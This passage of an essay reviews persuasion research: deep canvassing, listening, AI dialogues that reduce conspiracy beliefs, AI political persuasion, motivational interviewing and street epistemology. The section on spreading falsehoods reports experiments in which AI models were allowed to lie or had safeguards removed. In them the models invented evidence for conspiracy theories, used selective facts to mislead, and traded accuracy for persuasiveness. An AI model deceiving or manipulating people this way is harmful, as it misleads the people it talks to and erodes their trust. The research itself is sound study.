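It is less clear why hearing the story works. The 2023 paper reports that hearing the story affected several things that other research has linked to lower prejudice, and concludes that it works through several mechanisms. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses that paper as an example of a common inference that needs more assumptions than researchers tend to admit. A story might increase empathy and reduce prejudice without the empathy causing the drop in prejudice. An experiment that randomizes only the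 story can't show whether empathy was the cause.

### Listening, tested by itself

Until recently, nobody had tested respectful listening in the same way. The 2018 canvassers who left out the stories also lost the chance to listen to voters' stories, so the experiment showed only that the combination of storytelling and listening worked. Many people who train canvassers, managers or mediators believed that listening was the important part, since a person who feels heard should be less defensive.

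Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effects of stories and listening. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practiced high-quality listening. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) describes this kind of listening as asking open-ended questions, avoiding judgment and showing engagement. Some participants got both, some got one and some got neither. If listening makes people more open to a story, the story should have had a larger effect on those who also got good listening.

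The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, both right after the call and five weeks later, and it worked just as well without the special listening. The listening did make participants think more highly of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, and Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) adds that it made them less defensive. The theory had predicted all of these effects, but it had also predicted that they would make people easier to persuade, and they did not.

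Together with the earlier results, this shortens the list of what a persuasive conversation needs. In the 2018 experiment, stories and listening together had more effect than arguments. In the 2023 work, the voter's own stories weren't necessary, and nor was high-quality listening in the 2025 experiment. That leaves a good story about someone affected by the issue, which the video had also provided.

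The experiment could have missed an extra effect of listening of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and the main effects in this field aren't much larger. With 1,485 people split evenly four ways, the standard error on that extra effect would be about 0.10 standard deviations before adjusting for people's starting attitudes, though the adjustment probably reduces it a lot. The experiment also doesn't suggest that contempt is harmless, because the canvassers who weren't told to listen well were presumably still polite.

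Listening may also matter more outside a study. People who have agreed to a video call for research will usually stay until the end, but a voter can close the door and a friend can change the subject. In the 2018 canvass, about 30% of the people canvassers reached for the full conversation didn't complete it. A listener who keeps people talking might persuade more of them because the conversation lasts long enough to reach the story. The 2025 experiment wasn't designed to detect that effect.

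Two other kinds of listening differ from listening warmly before telling a prepared story. A persuader can listen to find out what bothers the other person and then change the appeal to fit. Russell Sage Foundation's *Persuasion-Oriented Listening* describes a project on this by Kalla, Broockman and Roni Porat, who also worked on the 2025 experiment. Motivational interviewing, a counseling method, uses listening to draw out a person's own reasons for change.

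People also have reasons to listen besides winning an argument. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* studies respect between opponents rather than persuasion, since people can respect someone without agreeing with them. For colleagues who have to keep working together, gaining respect may be more useful than persuading each other.

### Who should tell the story

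Sharing a voter's race, age or sex does not reliably make a canvasser more persuasive, though many campaigners assume it does, according to *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues. They first surveyed a small group of academics and campaign professionals, 80% of whom expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive.

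The researchers then pooled eight experiments with 6,139 observations. Six were canvassing studies on transgender people, immigration or abortion, in which canvassers were randomly assigned to voters. Without random assignment, canvassers might choose neighborhoods full of people like themselves, which might be easier or harder to persuade for other reasons. When canvasser and voter shared a race, the average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations rose by 0.007, and plausibly by no more than 0.06. Sharing a gender or being within 15 years of each other in age made no detectable difference either. The other two experiments, which used video calls between Democrats and Republicans to try to reduce hostility between the parties, showed the same pattern.

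One explanation is that people use a speaker's identity as a shortcut when they aren't paying much attention, and a ten-minute conversation makes them pay attention. But all the evidence is American, and the topic often had nothing to do with the characteristic the two people shared. Few pairs matched on race, gender and age at once, so the researchers can't rule out that matching on all three helps. They also didn't test whether it helps to share someone's politics, which may matter more than being the same age in an argument about policy.

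Deep canvassing may also work when a language model does it. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model hold a deep-canvassing conversation with some of their 1,108 American participants and discuss smartphones with the control group. Right afterwards, the canvassed group's prejudice was lower than the control group's by d = 0.12, and its support for pro-immigration policies was higher by 0.14. These effects are close to those of human canvassers on people who began a conversation, but the human canvassers' effects were measured at least several days later, when a demand effect would be weaker.

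Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. It is unclear how much of the original effect remained. If the standard deviation was around 25 points, the remaining effect would be d = 0.10, which is most of the original, but an earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that only 30 to 40% remained.

The team also found from the transcripts that attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having little, and the AI then told a specific immigrant's story. Stretches of conversation that only conveyed information did not predict change. This fits the human experiments, but it is a correlation. People who readily admit they lack experience may be easier to persuade whatever the AI says next.

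Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of AI conversation in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*. In a British experiment with 554 people, a roleplay that put participants in a refugee's position raised their willingness to support refugees by 9.7 percentage points more than a chat about everyday life did. An interview that encouraged people to reflect on their own views raised it by 2.9 points. Factual corrections raised it by 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. None of the conversations detectably changed participants' general perceptions of refugees, such as how threatening they seemed.

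Factual corrections worked better in Kenya, which hosts more than 600,000 refugees. Among 250 participants there, corrections raised support by 6.9 points and the roleplay raised it by 12.6. In a third study, which followed Britons for two weeks, the effects were weaker and no longer statistically significant.

Information can still persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat professional canvassers and debaters in written conversations, largely by supplying more information. Facts also matter more when the belief is a claim about evidence, as conspiracy theories are.

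### Beyond prejudice

Most of these experiments were about attitudes toward a group of people, and what happened to one member of the group is relevant to those attitudes. But a moving story about one person is weak evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nobody can give a first-hand account of one because none has happened.

Results on other subjects are mixed. During the 2020 presidential campaign, canvassers spoke with 695 voters by phone about the pandemic, health care and their own reasons for supporting Joe Biden. The Assembly reports that every 100 completed calls produced 3.1 new Biden supporters. On abortion, Kalla and Broockman mention a door-to-door experiment in which stories failed to persuade. In a later experiment in Maine, canvassers adapted their message to each voter's moral values. Voters became more willing to say they would take action, such as writing to Congress,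 but the evidence on whether their policy views had changed was inconclusive.

*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of the deep-canvassing conversations about jail policy discussed racism against Black people in the criminal legal system and half left race out. Both versions increased support for putting fewer people in jail a week later, and discussing racism didn't cause a backlash. But the effects held up poorly after people heard an opposing message, and they had also weakened after six months. The attitude changes in the studies about transgender people had withstood a hostile advertisement, so resistance to counterarguments may depend on the subject.

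Most of these studies did not use experienced canvassers. In the 2018 immigration canvass, their average age was 25 and none had done this kind of work before. But they had training, a tested script and about two months of preparation by the organizations they worked with, which is more than people usually have in an everyday argument. The Miami group had much more experience, and Kalla and Broockman think that may be why its effect was about twice as large.

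Climate change is a closer comparison for AI risk, since it also involves forecasts, technical evidence and policies that require sacrifices now. Kalla and Broockman say deep canvassing might not work on climate change, because people may find it harder to tell personal stories about it.

Campaigners in Canada say stories and respectful listening do change minds. Neighbours United, an environmental group, canvassed two small towns in British Columbia, asking about a switch to renewable energy in Trail and about tax breaks for oil and gas companies in Cranbrook. Its *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* gives "persuasion rates" of 40.1% and 37.3%. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* compares the 40% with the single-digit effects that organizers are usually glad to get, and calls it remarkably powerful.

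The two kinds of number aren't comparable. Neighbours United compared what residents said at the start and end of the same conversation, with no control group, as its report acknowledges. Residents gave their final answer to the canvasser who had just been kind to them, so a demand effect is very likely. Its percentages also count only residents who had room to move. Of everyone the canvassers spoke with, 22% moved significantly in Trail (264 of 1,181) and 10% in Cranbrook (66 of 661). When the group later invited everyone to a community discussion, nine people came, and none of them had changed their minds during a canvass. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the turnout doesn't support the higher figures.

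Controlled research on climate messages finds much smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. These were messages rather than conversations, so deep canvassing could do better. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) is closer to deep canvassing, because research assistants had brief conversations about climate change on people's doorsteps. But they read from a script about the scientific consensus and didn't exchange stories. With only 158 participants, the study could reliably detect only effects several times larger than those of most deep canvassing.

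## Does evidence change entrenched beliefs?

Evidence can change firmly held beliefs, at least when it addresses the reasons a person gives for them. The best support comes from experiments in which an AI model argued with people about conspiracy theories, which psychologists had often considered nearly immune to argument. Facts accounted for most of the persuasion in those conversations, and stories and warmth added little. The result was nearly the opposite in door-to-door canvassing in the United States, where canvassers who kept the arguments but left out the stories had no detectable effect.

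### Arguing with conspiracy believers

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists have thought that people believe such theories to meet a need, such as for certainty or control, or because believing marks them as part of a group. If so, evidence shouldn't change their minds much. Earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories had an average effect of only about 0.16 standard deviations, which fits this view.

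In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard a good answer to their own evidence. Someone who has read about the September 11 attacks for years often knows more about them than a friend who tries to change their mind, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can draw on information about nearly any theory and respond to whatever a person brings up.

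Each participant described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who had described a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. They randomly assigned some of these people to three rounds of written conversation with the model, which received their reasons, their rating, and instructions to talk them out of the theory. The control group chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets. The conversations took about eight minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

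In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. About 27% of treated people ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points.

The effect size in the first experiment was d = 1.15, which is very large for this field, partly because of how the researchers chose participants. They excluded everyone whose initial rating was below 50, so the remaining ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points, which makes d larger. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same drop would give a d of 0.67, still about eight times the effect of the 2018 immigration canvass.

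The change also lasted at least two months. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after 10 days and again after two months. At two months, average belief was within a tenth of a point of where it had been right after the conversation, and the true change was probably no more than about 2.3 points in either direction. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The COVID-19 fact-checks, by comparison, had no measurable effect after a month or two.

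People also became slightly less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed with them. Their average belief in 15 popular theories fell by 3 points, and two months later it was still 2.5 points lower than at the start.

The most committed believers changed less. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4). All participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that people who join conspiracy groups or attend their events might respond differently. They also doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

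### Removing one ingredient at a time

Besides presenting facts, the AI in the 2024 conversations was polite and patient, and it wrote fluently and at length. People may also have trusted it as a neutral party. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 Americans in total, that tested which of these features mattered. In the first, 1,290 believers talked with GPT-4, and the researchers changed one feature of the procedure at a time. The table shows how far belief fell on the 100-point scale.

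| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Researchers announce that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
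| Participants rate belief before describing their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but then used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the 3.8-point fall in belief may not have come from persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about something else.

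This result also makes a demand effect less likely, since people who heard the stories and emotional appeals could tell just as easily which view the AI was arguing for.

The instruction removed reasoning, counterarguments and sources along with the facts, so the experiment can't show which of these was needed to change people's minds. It was also too small to reliably detect differences between the other versions of less than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the standard version. Announcing the aim to persuade could plausibly have reduced the effect by 6 points or increased it by 2. The researchers didn't instruct the AI to be more aggressive in the debate version, which changed only what participants expected, so its result doesn't support being rude.

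The last two rows of the table address criticism of how the 2024 study measured belief. The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so they could lower their rating because they now thought the evidence was wrong, yet still believe the theory. People also gave their first rating right after writing about that evidence, which might have distorted it. Changing either part of the procedure left the effect about the same size.

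When the researchers asked for short replies, the AI wrote about half as many words, keeping most of the evidence but dropping the friendly remarks. It did much the same when they told it to inform people instead of persuading them. Dropping the friendly remarks did not make the AI detectably less persuasive, much as good listening had made people like a canvasser more without making the canvasser more persuasive. Across all the conversations, belief fell further when the AI's first message relied more on evidence, sources and experts. Rapport and storytelling showed no such link. This is only a correlation, but when asked what had persuaded them, most participants also pointed to facts and logic.

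The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single message that the AI wrote in response to the person's stated reasons. After adjusting for the control group, the message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Someone who isn't quick in an argument might therefore do nearly as well with a carefully researched email, although the experiment didn't test messages from friends.

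People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among those with low trust, belief fell by about 11 points more than in the control group. The dialogue also worked on people whose friends and family mostly believed the theory too. It worked less well on people who had already heard counterarguments and found them weak, so opening with a poor argument may make later ones less persuasive.

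Neither experiment measured how long the effect lasted, because participants rated their belief again only right after the conversation. The two-month result comes from the 2024 study. A single message might be as effective as a dialogue at first but have an effect that fades sooner.

Arguments from evidence have an advantage against old conspiracy theories, because investigators have had decades to collect the evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method on new theories, when little evidence was available. They ran dialogues within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. The dialogues lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, roughly half the usual effect.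 Almost nobody knew anything about Trump's attacker at that point, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and advising people to wait for better information.

Another group in each experiment read a fixed list of the known facts. The dialogue's effect was larger than the list's by 5.6 points after the attack on Trump and by 6.5 points after Kirk's death, so the list alone had an effect of only about one point.

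The later effects were inconsistent. Two months after the first experiment, people who had the dialogue were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious than the control groups about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

### Why did arguments fail on the doorstep?

No experiment has tested all the differences between door-to-door canvassing and chatbot conversations, but several have tested one or two. The simplest difference is timing. The canvassing researchers first surveyed voters about a week after the visit, when some of an argument's effect could have worn off, while the AI researchers usually surveyed people within minutes of the conversation.

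The two kinds of experiment were also meant to change different things. Evidence bears directly on a conspiracy theory, because the theory is a claim about what happened. An attitude, such as warmth toward immigrants, may not change even when a voter accepts the facts, as with the Trump supporters and the crime figures.

This can't be the whole explanation, because facts do change political opinions when an AI supplies them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analyzed more than 91,000 conversations in which AI models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models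 told to use deep canvassing did worse than both.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada, the standard conversation raised the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 percentage points. When the AI had to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.5 points. *Just the Facts* describes the loss of persuasiveness in Canada and Poland as dramatic, but removing the facts made no significant difference to vote choice in Poland or in the Canadian conversations supporting Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney.

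The effects in the United States were small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature*, reports that the conversations shifted preferences between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris by 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is more than political advertising usually achieves, and people knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

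*Nature* also published the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would affect a real election, and pointed out that people who agree to chat with a bot may be unusually open to it. Another asked how many people had switched sides, since a move from 100 to 98 is only a small change. The supplement partly answers this. Conversations in favor of Harris raised the share who intended to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and those in favor of Trump raised his share by 1.4. The first referee also objected that the evidence on strategies was only correlational. The version under review covered only the United States, but the published paper also includes the Canadian and Polish experiments, which varied the strategy at random.

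A third difference is tailoring. Canvassers used prepared talking points for everybody, while the AI answered each believer's own reasons. The fixed fact list did poorly, which suggests that tailoring matters, but a bare list also lacks an argument, and that could explain the result too. *Just the Facts* can't show whether tailoring matters, because even its single message was tailored.

In politics, tailoring seems to add little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the participant, such as their reasons for their opinion, increased its effect by less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The finding on interaction conflicts with Hackenburg's, whose models were 41 to 52%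 more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Perhaps tailoring matters more for conspiracy theories because rebutting evidence a believer doesn't rely on is useless, whereas one good argument about a tax or a rail line may work for most people.

The AI also knew far more than the canvassers and could share more of what it knew. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on information.

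The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, disappeared.

The conspiracy experiment, in which shorter replies worked as well as long ones, does not necessarily contradict this. The shorter replies still contained about 18 claims per conversation. In the contest with debaters, slowing and shortening the AI's replies made it lose about 4 points out of 14, and the conspiracy experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size.

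Deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain much of chatbots' effect on conspiracy beliefs. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), belief fell by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues conclude that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that an AI persuades people less when they see it as politically biased, and that they also trust chatbots less afterward.

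Durability is where conspiracy beliefs and political opinions differ most.

| Source | What changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on British policies | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between US candidates | About a month | About a third |
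| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Opinions on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The human persuaders in the last of these had no detectable effect by then. Effects on giving also faded. Right after the conversation, people who had talked to the AI donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers donated 7 pence more than the control group. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

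These experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Learning why the steel in the World Trade Center weakened gives someone an answer the next time the subject comes up, whereas someone who has moved a few points toward a policy will soon hear the case against it again.

### Can the same method spread falsehoods?

A method that works by supplying evidence should work better for true claims, and the 2024 study gave some support for this. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall, although there were too few of them to show much. But the AI nearly always argued for the truth, so the study offers little evidence about how well it could persuade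 people of false claims.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and an AI then argued for or against it. In three of the experiments, the AI was allowed to lie. The table shows the average change in belief on the usual scale from 0 to 100.

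| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. One participant gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. That estimate rose to 99% after the participant talked with an AI that invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false evidence.

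People also seemed to enjoy the false version more. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard the case against one did, and their trust in AI rose more.

Telling the AI to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of its arguments for a theory by about two-thirds, but made no detectable difference to the effect of its arguments against one. This drop was partly because the AI sometimes started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. GPT-5.2 did this most of the time even without that instruction, and when the researchers told it to promote a theory, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

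An accurate speaker can still mislead people. Even when instructed to be accurate, the AI raised belief in a theory by 4.6 points when it argued for it, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Advocates on either side of the AI debate could easily do the same without lying.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. Corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but these corrections came immediately and with an admission that the AI had misled them. Someone who hears a false claim from a friend seldom gets a prompt correction or an admission. The case against a theory also had a large effect on what people said they would post online, while the case for one had little.

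The participants all started out unsure, and unsure people are probably easier to persuade in either direction. So the experiments don't show that an AI could talk a firm skeptic into believing a conspiracy theory.

In politics, the most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. AI and professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' British conversations as accurate. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

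This doesn't mean that the false claims persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Models may make more false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to come up with 25 in one conversation.

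In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the candidate on the right, even though the researchers had told it to stick to facts. They checked accuracy with another AI, whose ratings of a set of news articles matched those of professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

But campaign talk is harder to fact-check than news. One referee asked whether praise for how Trump handled the pandemic was a factual claim at all. In the paper's own examples, the checker gave 0 out of 100 both to a passage praising Harris's openness and to one praising Trump's integrity. The scores therefore mix falsehood with opinion, and the gap between the candidates may partly reflect which opinions the checker marked down. The same referee thought the results might reassure some readers, since the AI was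 more civil than cable news and fairly accurate.

Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, people who had heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

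## Does asking questions work better than arguing?

No experiment has clearly shown that asking questions works better than arguing, although several popular methods assume it does. Someone who argues from facts has to get them right and guess which ones matter to the other person. Someone who asks questions can learn the other person's reasons, and should be less likely to provoke reactance, the urge to resist pressure. But the evidence for these methods ranges from randomized trials with months of follow-up to little more than enthusiasts' stories, and other researchers have tried and failed to repeat one well-known result.

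### Motivational interviewing

Counselors first used motivational interviewing with people who had drinking or drug problems. Its founders, the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, have defined it as a way to help people "explore and resolve ambivalence."

*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists five skills for counselors: asking open questions, affirming what the person is doing well, reflecting back what they said, summarizing it, and giving information or advice only with permission. A midwife might ask a new mother what she has heard about vaccines, and remark that she has clearly thought hard about her baby's safety. If the mother mentions a cousin whose child had a fever after a shot, the midwife could say that side effects seem to worry her more than the diseases do. The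 midwife would then sum up the mother's reasons for and against vaccinating and ask whether she would like to hear what doctors know about fevers.

The method assumes that people have mixed feelings about their own behavior. A heavy drinker usually has some reasons to stop, and the counselor tries to get the drinker to say them aloud and to notice how their life differs from the one they want. A mother who is unsure about vaccines must decide within weeks. But a colleague who is confident that AI poses no serious danger may have no such doubts to draw out and no decision to make.

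Arnaud Gagneur's team in Quebec adapted the method for maternity wards. In 2010 and 2011, research assistants in Sherbrooke visited 1,128 mothers a day or two after they gave birth, for a conversation meant to last 20 minutes. The comparison group was 1,249 babies whose mothers the team hadn't approached. According to the regional vaccine registry, 75.9% of the babies whose mothers were visited had received all their recommended vaccines at seven months, compared with 68.6% of the comparison group. In one respect this is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because the registry records what parents did.

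But the researchers didn't assign the mothers at random. More babies in the comparison group had been in the neonatal ward (13.8% against 4.5%), and more had older siblings. Babies with older siblings were about 11% less likely to be fully vaccinated, which would have made the method look better than it was. Gagneur and colleagues suggest instead that experienced mothers intend to vaccinate more, which would have made it look worse. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, babies whose mothers had the conversation were 8% more likely to be fully vaccinated (plausible range 3% to 14%), which comes to five or six percentage points.

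The team then ran a randomized trial with 2,695 participants at four Quebec hospitals. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among parents who had the conversation, the share who would "certainly" vaccinate their baby rose from 78% before it to 90% after. The control group received the usual brochure and didn't fill in a second questionnaire, because earlier research suggested that the brochure wouldn't change their answers. The trial's protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, planned a randomized comparison of actual vaccination at age three, to be completed in 2019, but a published result is hard to find.

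A French trial showed why the second questionnaire matters. In *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (2023), Verger, Cogordan and colleagues randomly assigned 733 mothers to either a 10- to 30-minute conversation with a trained midwife or a four-page leaflet. The mothers' answers to 13 questions gave a vaccine hesitancy score from 0 to 100. In *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers* (2026), Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues followed up with them about seven months later.

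| Mothers included | Group | Hesitancy at the start | Hesitancy at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, follow-up during the hospital stay | Conversation | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| | Leaflet | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| Those who replied after seven months | Conversation | 32.5 | 24.1 |
| | Leaflet | 29.9 | 25.8 |

Hesitancy fell about half as much among mothers who got only a leaflet as among those who talked to a midwife. The net effect was 5.8 points, or about d = 0.28. It was largest, at 9.9 points, among mothers who were most hesitant to begin with, while the effect on those with little hesitancy could have been due to chance.

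At seven months, the raw difference between the two groups' changes was 4.3 points, which suggests that much of the effect lasted. Ramalli and colleagues report 10.1 points after adjusting for the mothers' characteristics and for who replied. Only 407 of the 733 mothers replied, and hesitant mothers were less likely to. The adjustment relies on untestable assumptions about the missing mothers, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on. The trial didn't measure vaccination itself, which is mandatory for French children entering daycare or school.

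The midwife study also can't show that asking questions was what helped. The midwives had a 66-page guide to vaccines and used it to answer each mother's worries. Afterwards, 90% of the mothers said they had no questions left. A midwife who skipped the counseling techniques and spent 20 minutes answering questions might have done just as well. Tailored facts also worked in the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, where the AI openly argued.

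Research on vaccination as a whole has not shown that motivational interviewing works better than giving people information. Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2025) expected that it would when they reviewed 118 studies in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy*. In the four randomized trials that compared it with usual care, motivational interviewing made people 7% more likely to get vaccinated, but the plausible range was from 22% less likely to 45% more likely. If half of people get vaccinated under usual care, that range means between 39% and about 73% would with motivational interviewing. Education raised vaccination by 10% in 55 trials, with a plausible range of 3% to 16%.

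The estimate of 7% is close to Gagneur's 8%, so the trials don't contradict the Quebec result, but there are too few of them to confirm it. Many of the studies were also poorly done, and Labbé and colleagues note that researchers often didn't check whether the counselors were practicing the method. The UK government's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of intervention strategies to increase vaccination uptake* also found mixed effects in earlier reviews. *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States*, a more favorable review, calls motivational interviewing "highly effective" and cites the Quebec work as a leading example. That overstates the evidence that the method increases vaccination, though the French trial is reasonably good evidence that it can reduce hesitancy.

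### Street epistemology

Street epistemology is a way of questioning people about how they know what they believe. LessWrong's *Street Epistemology* describes it as a non-confrontational way to find the main causes of a cherished belief. The technique owes much to the philosopher Peter Boghossian, who described it in *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, and a community now uses it on many subjects besides religion.

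The interviewer asks for a claim the person cares about, checks exactly what they mean by it, then asks how confident they are and how they arrived at that confidence. According to *Against Street Epistemology*, a critical essay, interviewers are supposed to pick only one or two of the methods the person mentions, preferably the most important, and ask many questions about them.

Suppose a man is 90% sure that his late grandmother watches over him, because he can feel her presence. The interviewer might ask whether people of other religions could feel just as strongly about things he thinks are false, and if so, how he could tell which feelings to trust. The interviewer wouldn't present evidence against ghosts, but would hope the man decides for himself that 90% was too high.

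The essay's objection is that the questioner looks for places where people can't put their thinking into words. This is a fair concern, because failing to explain a belief is weak evidence against it. Many people would struggle to say how they know the Earth goes around the Sun.

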